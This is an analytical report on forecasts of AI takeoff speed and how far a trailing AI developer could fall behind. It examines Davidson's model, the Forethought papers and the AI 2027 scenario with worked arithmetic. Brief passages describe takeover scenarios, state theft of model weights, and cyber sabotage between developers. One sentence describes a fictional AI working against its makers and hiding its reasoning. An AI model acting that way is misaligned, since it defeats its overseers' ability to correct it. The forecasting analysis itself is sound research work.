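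Takeoff is shorter than the one-year delay in 10 to 20 per cent of the Monte Carlo runs. Davidson's probability in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* is higher, at about 25 per cent, mainly because he allows for sudden jumps that the simulation excludes. It rises to about 40 per cent if the median training requirement is 10^31 FLOP. For a race between developers, the automation of AI research is probably a better measure than the automation of the whole economy, and it starts earlier. Davidson gives only about a 10 per cent chance that AI goes from automating 20 per cent of AI research tasks to automating 100 per cent in under a year.

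A follower is still at risk in a longer takeoff, because the leader keeps improving its AI after reaching full automation. Davidson's best guess is that AI vastly better than people at almost every cognitive task would arrive less than a year after full automation, unless people deliberately slowed down. If he is right, a leader one year ahead would have such AI before its follower reached full automation, even if the takeoff up to full automation took three years or more.

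### How many rivals such a world would contain

The simulation doesn't specify how many developers take part. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* suggests that a faster takeoff would involve fewer developers, because other companies and governments would see fewer early demonstrations of what AI can do and have less time to respond. It also says that a faster takeoff makes it easier for power imbalances to arise. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a September 2023 talk, Davidson named concentration of power as a risk of accelerated progress and urged AI companies to set up outside oversight and strong information security before progress accelerates.

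Alexander's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* (CCF stands for compute-centric framework), published on Astral Codex Ten, draws on conversations with people involved in the report, including Kokotajlo. It describes a world where three to ten large companies can train the biggest models, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Baidu as the likely candidates at the time. If all copies of one company's model share the same values, Alexander reasoned, the AIs might form factions by company and bargain with one another much as countries do. He expected the United States and China each to put AI in key positions to get ahead of the other, and to postpone dealing with doubts about its loyalty. All of this would have to happen within three or four years.

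The range of three to ten is a judgment about the industry, not a result of the model, but the two are compatible. In Davidson's model, the largest training run uses about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute a few years after wake-up, which leaves room for several others of similar size.

Rivals might also change the speed of the takeoff. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* argues that technologies with great military or commercial value attract many competitors, who explore different approaches at the same time. That would raise the payoff from extra research effort, the third input in Davidson's ranking. In reply to a comment, the reviewer conceded that other fields of research share this feature to some extent. But competitors who keep their results secret would repeat much of each other's work, which would lower that payoff.

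Continuous progress doesn't guarantee that a trailing developer stays in contention. In the six-month case, progress is continuous, but a rival one year behind misses the entire takeoff. Alexander's conclusion that no single model could seize the far frontier of technology therefore doesn't follow from his central assumption that progress will be continuous. For several developers to stay in contention, either the delays between them must be short compared with the takeoff, or discoveries must pass quickly from one to another. The Full Takeoff Model assumes the second condition by pooling all research, but doesn't address the first.

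## What do estimates of a software intelligence explosion imply for a trailing developer?

The Full Takeoff Model combines software progress with chips, investment and economic growth. Two papers published by Forethought in 2025 isolate software progress, starting from the point where AI can do all AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether progress would then keep accelerating. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, simulates how fast and how far progress would go. Both papers hold the supply of chips fixed, and neither simulates a second developer.

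### Would full automation make progress accelerate?

The implications for a trailing developer depend on whether r, the returns to software research, is above 1. Eth and Davidson base their estimates of r on historical data, comparing how fast software became more efficient with how fast the number of researchers grew. They put most weight on image recognition, for which Epoch AI found an r of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

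These figures cover only efficiency. They leave out both new capabilities and techniques, such as fine-tuning, that improve a model after its main training. Eth and Davidson think that including each could raise r by up to a factor of two, which would put it at roughly 1 to 4. But researchers had ever more chips throughout the period these data cover. To estimate r without that growth, Eth and Davidson lower the range to 0.5 to 2, so they consider acceleration fairly likely but far from certain.

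Software can improve quickly in the first year even if r is below 1. In the simplest version of the paper's model, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times better in ten months, which Eth and Davidson compare to the current growth in AI capacity from software and chips combined. If r is 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

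### How the simulation works

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when a developer deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. From there the calculation repeats a few simple steps:

1. Take the recent doubling time of software, which they put at three months, and divide it by the initial speed-up from the new AI.
2. After each doubling, multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of AI labour doubles.
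3. Subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

A "doubling" here means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Better capabilities count, so the doubling time is shorter than the six months in the first paper.

For each run, the Monte Carlo simulation draws four inputs at random:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
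| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the effect of more AI labour on the pace | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. The other three inputs are uniform on a log scale, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

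At the median values, software first doubles in 11 days, and each later doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. Software improves much faster at the start than in Runs 1 to 3, but its progress accelerates much less.

### Where the inputs come from

The estimate of the initial speed-up is based mainly on surveys of AI researchers. Their answers implied a speed-up of 10, 21 or 28 times, depending on how the interviewers framed the question. A simple economic model gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

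For r, they start from the image-recognition estimate and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware on which to find easy gains | 1.7 |
| Easy gains used up by about 2030 | 1.2 |

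Most of these adjustments are guesses, and several are big enough to move r across the threshold of 1 on their own. The simulation therefore uses a wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, and r starts above 1 in just under 60 per cent of draws.

The distance to the limits is the least certain input. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 FLOP, and Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher will take 10^28, so matching human learning would make training about 10,000 times as efficient. They add another four to ten factors of ten because human learning is itself far from optimal. People see little data for the size of their brains, and much of that data is unrelated to their work. Davidson and Houlden put the total at 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as one year of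 progress.

### What the runs produce

| Progress at the recent rate | Fits into a year or less | Fits into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57 per cent of runs | 41 per cent |
| At least 10 years | 18 per cent | 12 per cent |

Davidson and Houlden round the first column to 60 and 20 per cent and advise against trusting more than the first digit. They measure "years of progress" by the recent combined gains from chips and software, and assume that each contributed half. Software alone must therefore improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year.

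About 60 per cent of the draws for the initial speed-up are six times or more, and about 17 per cent are 20 times or more, the speed needed for ten years of progress in one year. The one-year results are therefore close to what the initial speed-up would give if the pace stayed constant. Acceleration matters much more for the four-month results. Three years of progress fit into four months in 41 per cent of runs, although only a fifth of draws start fast enough for that.

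The paper's sensitivity analysis changes the main inputs one at a time:

- Doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast.
- A higher r makes progress accelerate faster and for longer. Starting from 2.4, r stays above 1 for more than half the distance to the limits. Starting from 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance, and from 0.6 progress never accelerates.
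- More distant limits let progress accelerate for longer and level off higher.

Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants of the model. In one, developers have to train each new AI from scratch and use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the training. This changes the probabilities by at most two percentage points. The other begins earlier, with AI that speeds up research gradually. It raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17 to 32 per cent, probably because it also uses a higher r and more distant limits.

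By their own rough comparison, the takeoff in AI 2027 is faster than about 80 per cent of their runs.

### A follower four months behind

Eth and Davidson touch on leads when they discuss governance. They expect agreements to be easier if every developer knows that no other is building superhuman AI too quickly. Fast development would raise the prospect of one developer "pulling far ahead of the others on short notice". They add that outsiders find software progress hard to observe, so a follower might not know how far behind it was. The main text of Davidson and Houlden's paper doesn't discuss leads.

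We can still apply their results to a follower with arithmetic. If the follower traces the leader's path four months later, the gap at any moment is the progress the leader has made in the past four months.

| Leader's pace | Gap, in years of recent progress | Gap in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 4 months | 2 times |
| 3 years of progress a year | 1 year | 10 times |
| 10 years of progress a year | 3.3 years | about 2,000 times |

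For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT.

The table assumes that the leader keeps a steady pace for at least four months. It also assumes that the follower has as much compute as the leader, does equally good research and learns nothing extra from the leader. The clock-time lead stays at four months, as in Run 1.

Assuming an even pace understates the largest gap, because progress is very uneven in most of the dramatic runs. The four-month column of the simulation's results gives a better estimate, since this follower is four months behind. At its widest, the gap would be at least three years of progress in about 40 per cent of runs and at least ten years in about 10 per cent. It would then shrink as the leader approached the limits of software and slowed down.

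Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that because AI will help to build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The arithmetic only partly supports this, because the leader's advantage in capability can become very large but lasts only while the leader is improving quickly. The follower still reaches every level four months later. To make the advantage durable, the leader would have to use it while it lasted.

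### Scarce research compute

If the main objections to these forecasts are right, the leader would progress more slowly, and the same four-month lag would mean a smaller capability gap. The best-known objection is that AI researchers will run out of compute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden take a middle position, assuming that more thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments, at a fixed rate of exchange.

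Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested that rate of exchange in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when prices change. Above 1, compute and labour can replace each other well enough that plentiful AI labour keeps speeding up research. Below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits the pace of research. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute. Davidson and Houlden's assumption corresponds to exactly 1.

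Whitfill and Wu collected wages, compute prices, staff numbers and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then fitted two models to the same 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

In the baseline model, research uses compute of any kind. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms responded by using far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, so the two are good substitutes and a software intelligence explosion is possible.

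In the other model, research needs experiments nearly as large as the best current models. The largest training runs grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute itself became cheaper. The estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. An explosion would then require discoveries to become easier as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

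The paper doesn't claim to know which model is right. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the estimate, and doing so changes the estimate drastically. The baseline is also less robust than the paper suggests. The paper describes the results of its checks as similar throughout, yet calculating compute prices differently lowers the baseline estimate to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line.

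The second model also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs they are studying.

One of Forethought's two main replies to the compute objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This reply works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, but not if experiments have to scale with the best models, because better algorithms improve both in the same proportion.

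The other reply is that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their second model, but AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to remove the bottleneck, because a fixed 1,000-fold advantage isn't enough.

Davidson and Houlden have a stronger argument from past progress. They point out that the best models have grown along with compute, so developers can't run more experiments at that scale than before, yet software has improved quickly. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu's second model, though it doesn't show that progress could continue at many times its present speed. Davidson and Houlden lower r from 4 to 3 to account for the lack of new compute, which is a small correction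 if the second model is even roughly right.

### How a bottleneck can help the developer with more chips

A compute bottleneck slows both developers, but it can lengthen the lead of the one with more compute. If the follower has half the leader's research compute, then with the same software it can run half as many AI researchers and experiments. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, it improves its software at about 66 per cent of the leader's pace, so the same improvement takes it about 52 per cent longer.

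Suppose both developers start at the same level, and the leader makes three years' worth of progress in 12 months while the follower needs about 18. If scarce compute makes research three times slower for both, the leader needs 36 months and the follower about 55. If both progress at a steady pace, the follower is about one year of progress behind when the leader finishes in either case. But having fewer chips delays the follower by about six months in the fast case and 19 months in the slow one.

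A bottleneck on experiments also makes it harder for the follower to compensate. If AI labour can replace experiments, a follower that steals the leader's software gets better AI researchers, which speed up its own work. If experiments set the pace, stealing the software closes the software gap immediately, but the follower's chips still limit how fast it can do later research, and hiring better scientists wouldn't help much.

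The leader's algorithms may work less well for a developer with fewer chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses evidence that past algorithmic progress has mostly benefited very large training runs. If that continues, a stolen method could be much less useful to a trailing developer that can't train models as large as the leader's.

The follower could avoid part of the problem by training smaller models. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a developer with half the leader's research compute can run as many experiments as the leader if its largest training run is also half the size. It would then make algorithmic progress as fast as the leader, but with a permanently smaller model. If the follower has more chips than the leader, the same argument favours the follower.

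### Limits on running research in parallel

Even with enough chips for every experiment, a software intelligence explosion might not happen. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that the standard models put no limit on how fast a large enough workforce can advance technology. Davidson and Houlden's parameter p reduces the benefit of each additional researcher, but never to zero. At their median value, multiplying AI labour by a million makes progress about 60 times faster, and multiplying it by a million again makes progress another 60 times faster.

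Trammell's counterexample is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Similarly, in AI training, more chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a single experiment. The researchers also have to divide up the work and learn from each other's results, or they will make the same discoveries many times.

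He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. Better technology, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, can raise this ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, growth speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating.

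Trammell still thinks that automated research would probably lead to an explosion. AI researchers can share code and memories instantly, so switching from people to AI may raise the ceiling a lot at once. They can also become more intelligent, regardless of how many there are. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

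This limit affects a follower in the opposite way to a compute bottleneck. A leader with twice as many chips gains little if its additional researchers only repeat each other's work. The follower can then use fewer chips and still keep pace, as long as it has enough to reach the limit and its coordination tools are as good as the leader's.

Trammell also says that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't leave to found competitors. He mentions this as a reason for faster progress, but it would also help the leader by closing one of the routes by which its ideas now reach rivals.

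### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Forethought's papers are about what happens after full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Trammell, Whitfill and Wu, examined how strong the feedback is now. They concluded that it is too weak for acceleration to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

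Their test multiplies three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows
- how much more research effort a developer gets from a more capable AI
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The return to research is about 1, because both algorithms and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. The third number is about 6.5, so the product of the three exceeds 1 only if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

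The best available estimate is a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and his co-authors think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, which would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

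This conclusion is less secure than the difference between 9 and 15 suggests. The paper also lists a newer estimate that algorithms as a whole improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the feedback would already be strong enough. Other corrections would raise the threshold. For example, it is higher if research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

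The finding also doesn't contradict Forethought's forecast, because the missing strength could come from automating the tasks that people still do. Cunningham and his co-authors expect each new point on the index to add more to research than earlier points did, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The gap between developers can widen even without a software intelligence explosion. If AI help only doubles the leader's pace and progress then stays at that speed, a follower four months behind will soon trail by what used to be eight months of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that if progress accelerates, even small differences in technical skill between developers could become large differences in capability and power.

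Cunningham and his co-authors think the acceleration is more likely to begin with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than with all of AI's abilities at once. A leader could then be years ahead in AI research while its lead on tasks that are harder to check stayed close to the original four months.

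## How does AI 2027 model the American leader and its Chinese follower?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent through 2027, in a takeoff that starts with programming. It was published with several forecasts. The takeoff forecast simulates only OpenBrain, so readers have to work out DeepCent's path by combining the story with co-author Romeo Dean's two forecasts, on computing power and on security.

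The AI Futures Project replaced AI 2027's takeoff forecast with a new model in December 2025, but the story's figures for both companies come from the April 2025 version.

### The four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027. With 5 per cent of its chips, the company can then run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as its best programmer. A superhuman AI researcher has the same advantage in all AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher surpasses the superhuman one by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. Artificial superintelligence has a similar advantage over the best people at every cognitive task.

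| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Median date (80% interval) | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
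| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

The last column follows the "race" ending, in which OpenBrain doesn't slow down. The human-only time is how long OpenBrain's researchers would need with the same staff and chips but without the new AI's help.

For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. They gave a 25 per cent chance that the missing skills would need only new training tasks, which would take people about two years to build. In the remaining 60 per cent, the step needs either much more efficient training or a new scientific idea, and takes about five years.

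The 19 years for the second step come from a rule of diminishing returns, in which each equal gain in ability multiplies the total research effort needed by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that AI would match OpenBrain's median researcher after ten years' worth of research and become a superhuman researcher after five more, so total effort grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next milestone requires twice as large a gain in ability, so effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 and then by 1.5 again, to almost 34 years, which is 19 more than the 15 already spent.

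The answer depends heavily on the five-year guess. Changing the guess to ten years gives 60 years for the second step under the same rule. The final step uses that rule with a jump about one and a half times as large. The upper end of its interval is a million years, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think is probably too high.

### Where the multipliers come from

The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder combines guesses about how such a coder would save research time, for example by letting a company use all its chips on its most urgent project. The guesses multiply to 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 5.

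The same method gave 417 for a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and relied on surveys instead, which pointed to 26 and 24. One of these estimates starts with human researchers working 30 times as fast. Each would have only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking, so they put the real gain at 7 times. They then adjusted for having 30 times as many researchers, all as good as the company's best but too alike to catch one another's mistakes. The estimate of 5 for the previous milestone came from the method they rejected here, which they acknowledge is a reason to think 5 is too high.

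For its higher multipliers, AI 2027 draws on a survey of eight people its team knew who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were asked how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which better choice of experiments accounted for 3.25. AI 2027 places a superintelligent researcher two such gaps above a superhuman one, which makes research about ten times faster again and brings the multiplier to 250. For artificial superintelligence, it uses a further factor of eight.

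### One interval worked by hand

Kokotajlo and Lifland specify only that the multiplier rises exponentially between milestones. Suppose that the multiplier grows by the same factor with every equal share of the human-only work. The step from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher then looks like this:

| Part of the 19 human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 25 to 44 | 53 days |
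| Second quarter | 44 to 79 | 30 days |
| Third quarter | 79 to 141 | 17 days |
| Last quarter | 141 to 250 | 9 days |

Each quarter of the 19 years of human work contains 4.75 years. Together the four quarters take 109 days, or 0.3 years, which matches the published median. If the multiplier had stayed at 25, the 19 years of work would have taken nine months. The same method gives 0.16 years for the final step, which also matches the published figure.

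The published medians for the three steps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. They add up to about nine months and lead to December 2027, the story's date for superintelligence. The simulation's median is four months later because the distributions have long tails, so a step can exceed its median by much more than it can fall short of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the story and the forecast differ because they kept adjusting the forecast after fixing the story's dates. This fits Lifland's comment to AXRP that the story was not simply copied from the forecast.

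### What the intervals include

The published intervals show that the speed of the takeoff is extremely uncertain. At the fast end, OpenBrain has superintelligence three months after its superhuman coder. By then, a follower two months behind would have had its own superhuman coder for only a month. At the slow end, the same progress takes more than 70 years, so a two-month lag hardly matters.

Even these intervals omit some of the uncertainty, because the simulation varies the human-only times but holds the multipliers at their best guesses. One of the surveys behind the figure of 25 had a range of 8 to 139. Halving all the multipliers would double the length of every step.

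The forecast also assumes no growth in training compute or in compute for experiments, which probably makes its predicted progress too slow. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the leading company's chips will more than double during 2027, from the equivalent of 7 million Nvidia H100s in the first quarter to 15 million in the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland list both the fixed multipliers and the fixed compute as limitations they had no time to remove.

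### DeepCent's chips

Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow tenfold between March 2025 and the end of 2027. The two or three largest AI developers would each have 15 to 20 per cent of it by then, up from between 5 and 10 per cent. China's share would stay at 12 or 13 per cent, counting smuggled chips and some of those in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

China's share of the world's AI compute hardly changes, but its leading developer's share grows a great deal. At the end of 2024, Chinese developers were using only 2 or 3 per cent of the world's AI compute to work on advanced general AI, because companies used the rest of China's chips for other purposes. Dean expected this to reach 12 per cent by the end of 2027, as the government merged the country's efforts into one. In the story, the merger begins in mid-2026 and gives DeepCent almost half of China's AI compute.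 By August 2027, DeepCent has nearly all of China's AI compute, or 10 per cent of the world's, compared with OpenBrain's 20 per cent.

Dean describes his estimates of who owns and uses the world's chips as uncertain but informed, and mostly independent of the story. His figures for how OpenBrain divides its chips between training, experiments and customers depend much more on the story's rapid progress.

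### Theft and sabotage

The other input to DeepCent's position is theft. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) distinguishes between stealing a model's weights and stealing algorithmic secrets. Stealing weights means copying several terabytes from a guarded data centre. The most useful algorithmic ideas from a month of research might fit into ten kilobytes, and an employee could memorise them or take them to a new job.

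In the story, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, in February 2027. DeepCent still has to get it running efficiently but doesn't have to develop a model of that quality itself. A smaller flow of secrets continues until August, when the US government catches the last spy by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees. After that, DeepCent has to train its own models.

Dean had some evidence that a theft was likely. At a security workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a leading American model before 2030. They were not asked how much a theft would speed up the thief. Dean assumed that the theft would happen in early 2027.

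In the story, DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 in August 2027. Without the assumed theft, if it were still six months behind, it would have had roughly the multiplier OpenBrain had in February, about 3.

Sabotage, by contrast, widens OpenBrain's lead. Dean assumes that American cyberattacks, together with the precautions they force on DeepCent, slow it by 10 per cent in August 2027 and 40 per cent in December, while DeepCent slows OpenBrain by only 3 and 5 per cent. In a second poll, Dean asked about ten people how much better at hacking the American AI would have to be for sabotage to add a month to its lead within three months. They answered that it would have to handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as the Chinese AI could. In Dean's figures, OpenBrain's advantage on this measure reaches 50 times by December.

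This adds a feedback loop that Runs 1 to 3 don't have, in which a larger capability gap makes sabotage more effective and sabotage widens the gap further. Its effect is modest in Dean's numbers. Without it, DeepCent's multiplier in December would be about 330 instead of 200, which is still only a third of OpenBrain's.

### The lag at each date

The next table combines the multipliers from Dean's security forecast with the lags and compute shares from the story and his compute forecast. The February 2028 multipliers come from the story's "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain stops to make its AI safe.

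The last column, added for this report, shows how long ago OpenBrain had DeepCent's current multiplier, assuming steady percentage growth between Dean's dates.

| Date | Multipliers (OpenBrain, DeepCent) | Share of world AI compute (OpenBrain, DeepCent) | Stated lag | Lag implied by the multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | – | 14%, 6% | about 6 months | – |
| December 2026 | 2, 1.5 | – | about 6 months | 8 months |
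| April 2027, after the theft | 5, 4 | – | – | 1 month |
| August 2027 | 25, 10 | 20%, 10% | 2 months | 2.3 months |
| October 2027 | – | – | 2 months | – |
| Race ending, about November 2027 | – | – | 3 months | – |
| Race ending, December 2027 | 1,000, 200 | 20%, 12% | – | 1.8 months |
| Slowdown ending, December 2027 | – | 50%, 10% | none | – |
| Slowdown ending, February 2028 | 200, 150 | – | "close behind" | – |

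Only OpenBrain's milestone dates were simulated, and the authors still chose the dates in the story themselves. None of the published texts describes an equation for DeepCent. Dean's appendix lists its multipliers without deriving them. The lags of six, two and three months are judgments, as are the effects of the theft and the sabotage.

*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. It describes its account of 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, and says progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

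Some of these figures were set separately and don't agree. In August 2027, DeepCent moves at half of OpenBrain's pace, which AI 2027 attributes mainly to DeepCent's shortage of chips. But Kokotajlo and Lifland define every company's multiplier in terms of the staff and chips they project for OpenBrain. With a multiplier of 10 to OpenBrain's 25, DeepCent would therefore move at only 40 per cent of OpenBrain's pace even with the same staff and chips, and having fewer chips would slow it further. The race ending also has DeepCent falling further behind in late 2027, while Dean's multipliers imply that its lag shrinks slightly.

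The growth in the lag from two months to three is still close to what a simple simulation would give. If DeepCent is two months behind on 1 August and has half of OpenBrain's chips, it moves at 71 per cent of OpenBrain's speed at any given level of capability, as in Run 2. Over the next four months it makes progress that took OpenBrain 2.8 months, so by 1 December it is 3.2 months behind. If sabotage slowed DeepCent by a further 25 per cent, midway between Dean's figures for August and December, the lag would be almost four months.

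### Spending the lead on safety

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 because of evidence that it is working against its makers. Its replacement, Safer-1, has less freedom to hide its reasoning. *AI 2027* puts Agent-4's multiplier at 70 and Safer-1's at only 20. OpenBrain begins the change in October with a two-month lead and has lost that lead by December, after about two months of work on safety.

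OpenBrain regains the lead by getting more chips. The President merges the five largest trailing American projects into it, which raises its share of the world's AI compute to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

That lead is very small in clock time, since going from 150 to 200 takes about five days on the takeoff forecast's median path. The equation in Run 2 would put a developer with five times as many chips about a month ahead after two months, even without sabotage. AI 2027 estimates a smaller lead, perhaps because OpenBrain is still accepting limits on its AI for safety.

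### What a two-month lag is worth

The stated lag stays at about two months, but it represents more research as the multiplier rises. Two months of AI-assisted research equal about four years of human-only work at a multiplier of 25, and about 42 years at a multiplier of 250.

Those figures assume the multiplier was already that high two months earlier. In the forecast it was lower, so the leader did less in those months. The table's last column accounts for this by using the median path worked out above.

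| OpenBrain's multiplier | Two months at that multiplier throughout | Two months of progress leading up to it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 months | – |
| 25 | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 250 | 42 years | 15 years |
| 2,000 | 333 years | 97 years |

If its multiplier stayed at 250, OpenBrain could do 42 years of work in the next two months. But its lead over a rival that reached the previous milestone two months ago is at most 19 years of work, because that is all the work between the two milestones.

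On this path, the last step to superintelligence takes slightly less than two months. When OpenBrain completes it, a follower two months behind has only just built a superintelligent AI researcher. That follower has a multiplier of about 250 and would reach superintelligence two months later if it could keep the same pace.

Fifteen human-only years probably represent a smaller advance than 15 years at the recent pace, the measure used in Davidson and Houlden's estimates. Recent progress came partly from adding chips and staff, but the human-only forecast holds both fixed.

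### Objections to the forecasts

The most obvious weakness of the takeoff forecast is how much it relies on intuition. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer acknowledging this, and argued that judgment is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from. This lack of evidence is a good reason to use wide ranges, but their simulation gives the multipliers no range. They also divided the inputs between them instead of each estimating all of them, and they say the result is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

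Forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, partially checked the simulation's takeoff estimates. Three of them put the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher at a median of one year, more than three times as long as the simulation's figure. Four put the step before it at 0.55 years, compared with the simulation's 0.3. In a slower takeoff, a two-month lag would leave the follower with a smaller gap in capability.

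Some critics doubt that multipliers as high as 25 or 250 are possible, because the tasks that AI can't speed up would hold back the rest. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that choosing better experiments would speed up progress even if each experiment took as long as before. This answers the argument in principle, but how much it raises the multiplier depends on how much better than the best people an AI could be at choosing experiments. To estimate that, they have only the survey of eight acquaintances and their guess that human ability is far from the limit.

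Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree with Davidson about r, the returns to software research. Their median inputs imply a value of about 4, while Davidson and Houlden start from 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that measuring how efficiently new methods reach old results understates progress, because new methods can also do things that old ones never could. Their example is that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without playing as well as the best computer programs. The example supports a value above Davidson's but doesn't show that it should be 4. A higher r makes progress accelerate more, so the same two-month lag would mean a larger capability gap.

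The story's assumption of a single dominant American company is also questionable. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's domestic rivals three to nine months behind, and in July 2027 they release AIs that approach the coder OpenBrain had in January. DeepCent is two months behind in August, so it is probably the closest follower in the world, a position it owes to the theft. The American rivals don't lack chips, since Dean gives Google 16 per cent of the world's AI compute for this work at the end of 2027, more than DeepCent has.

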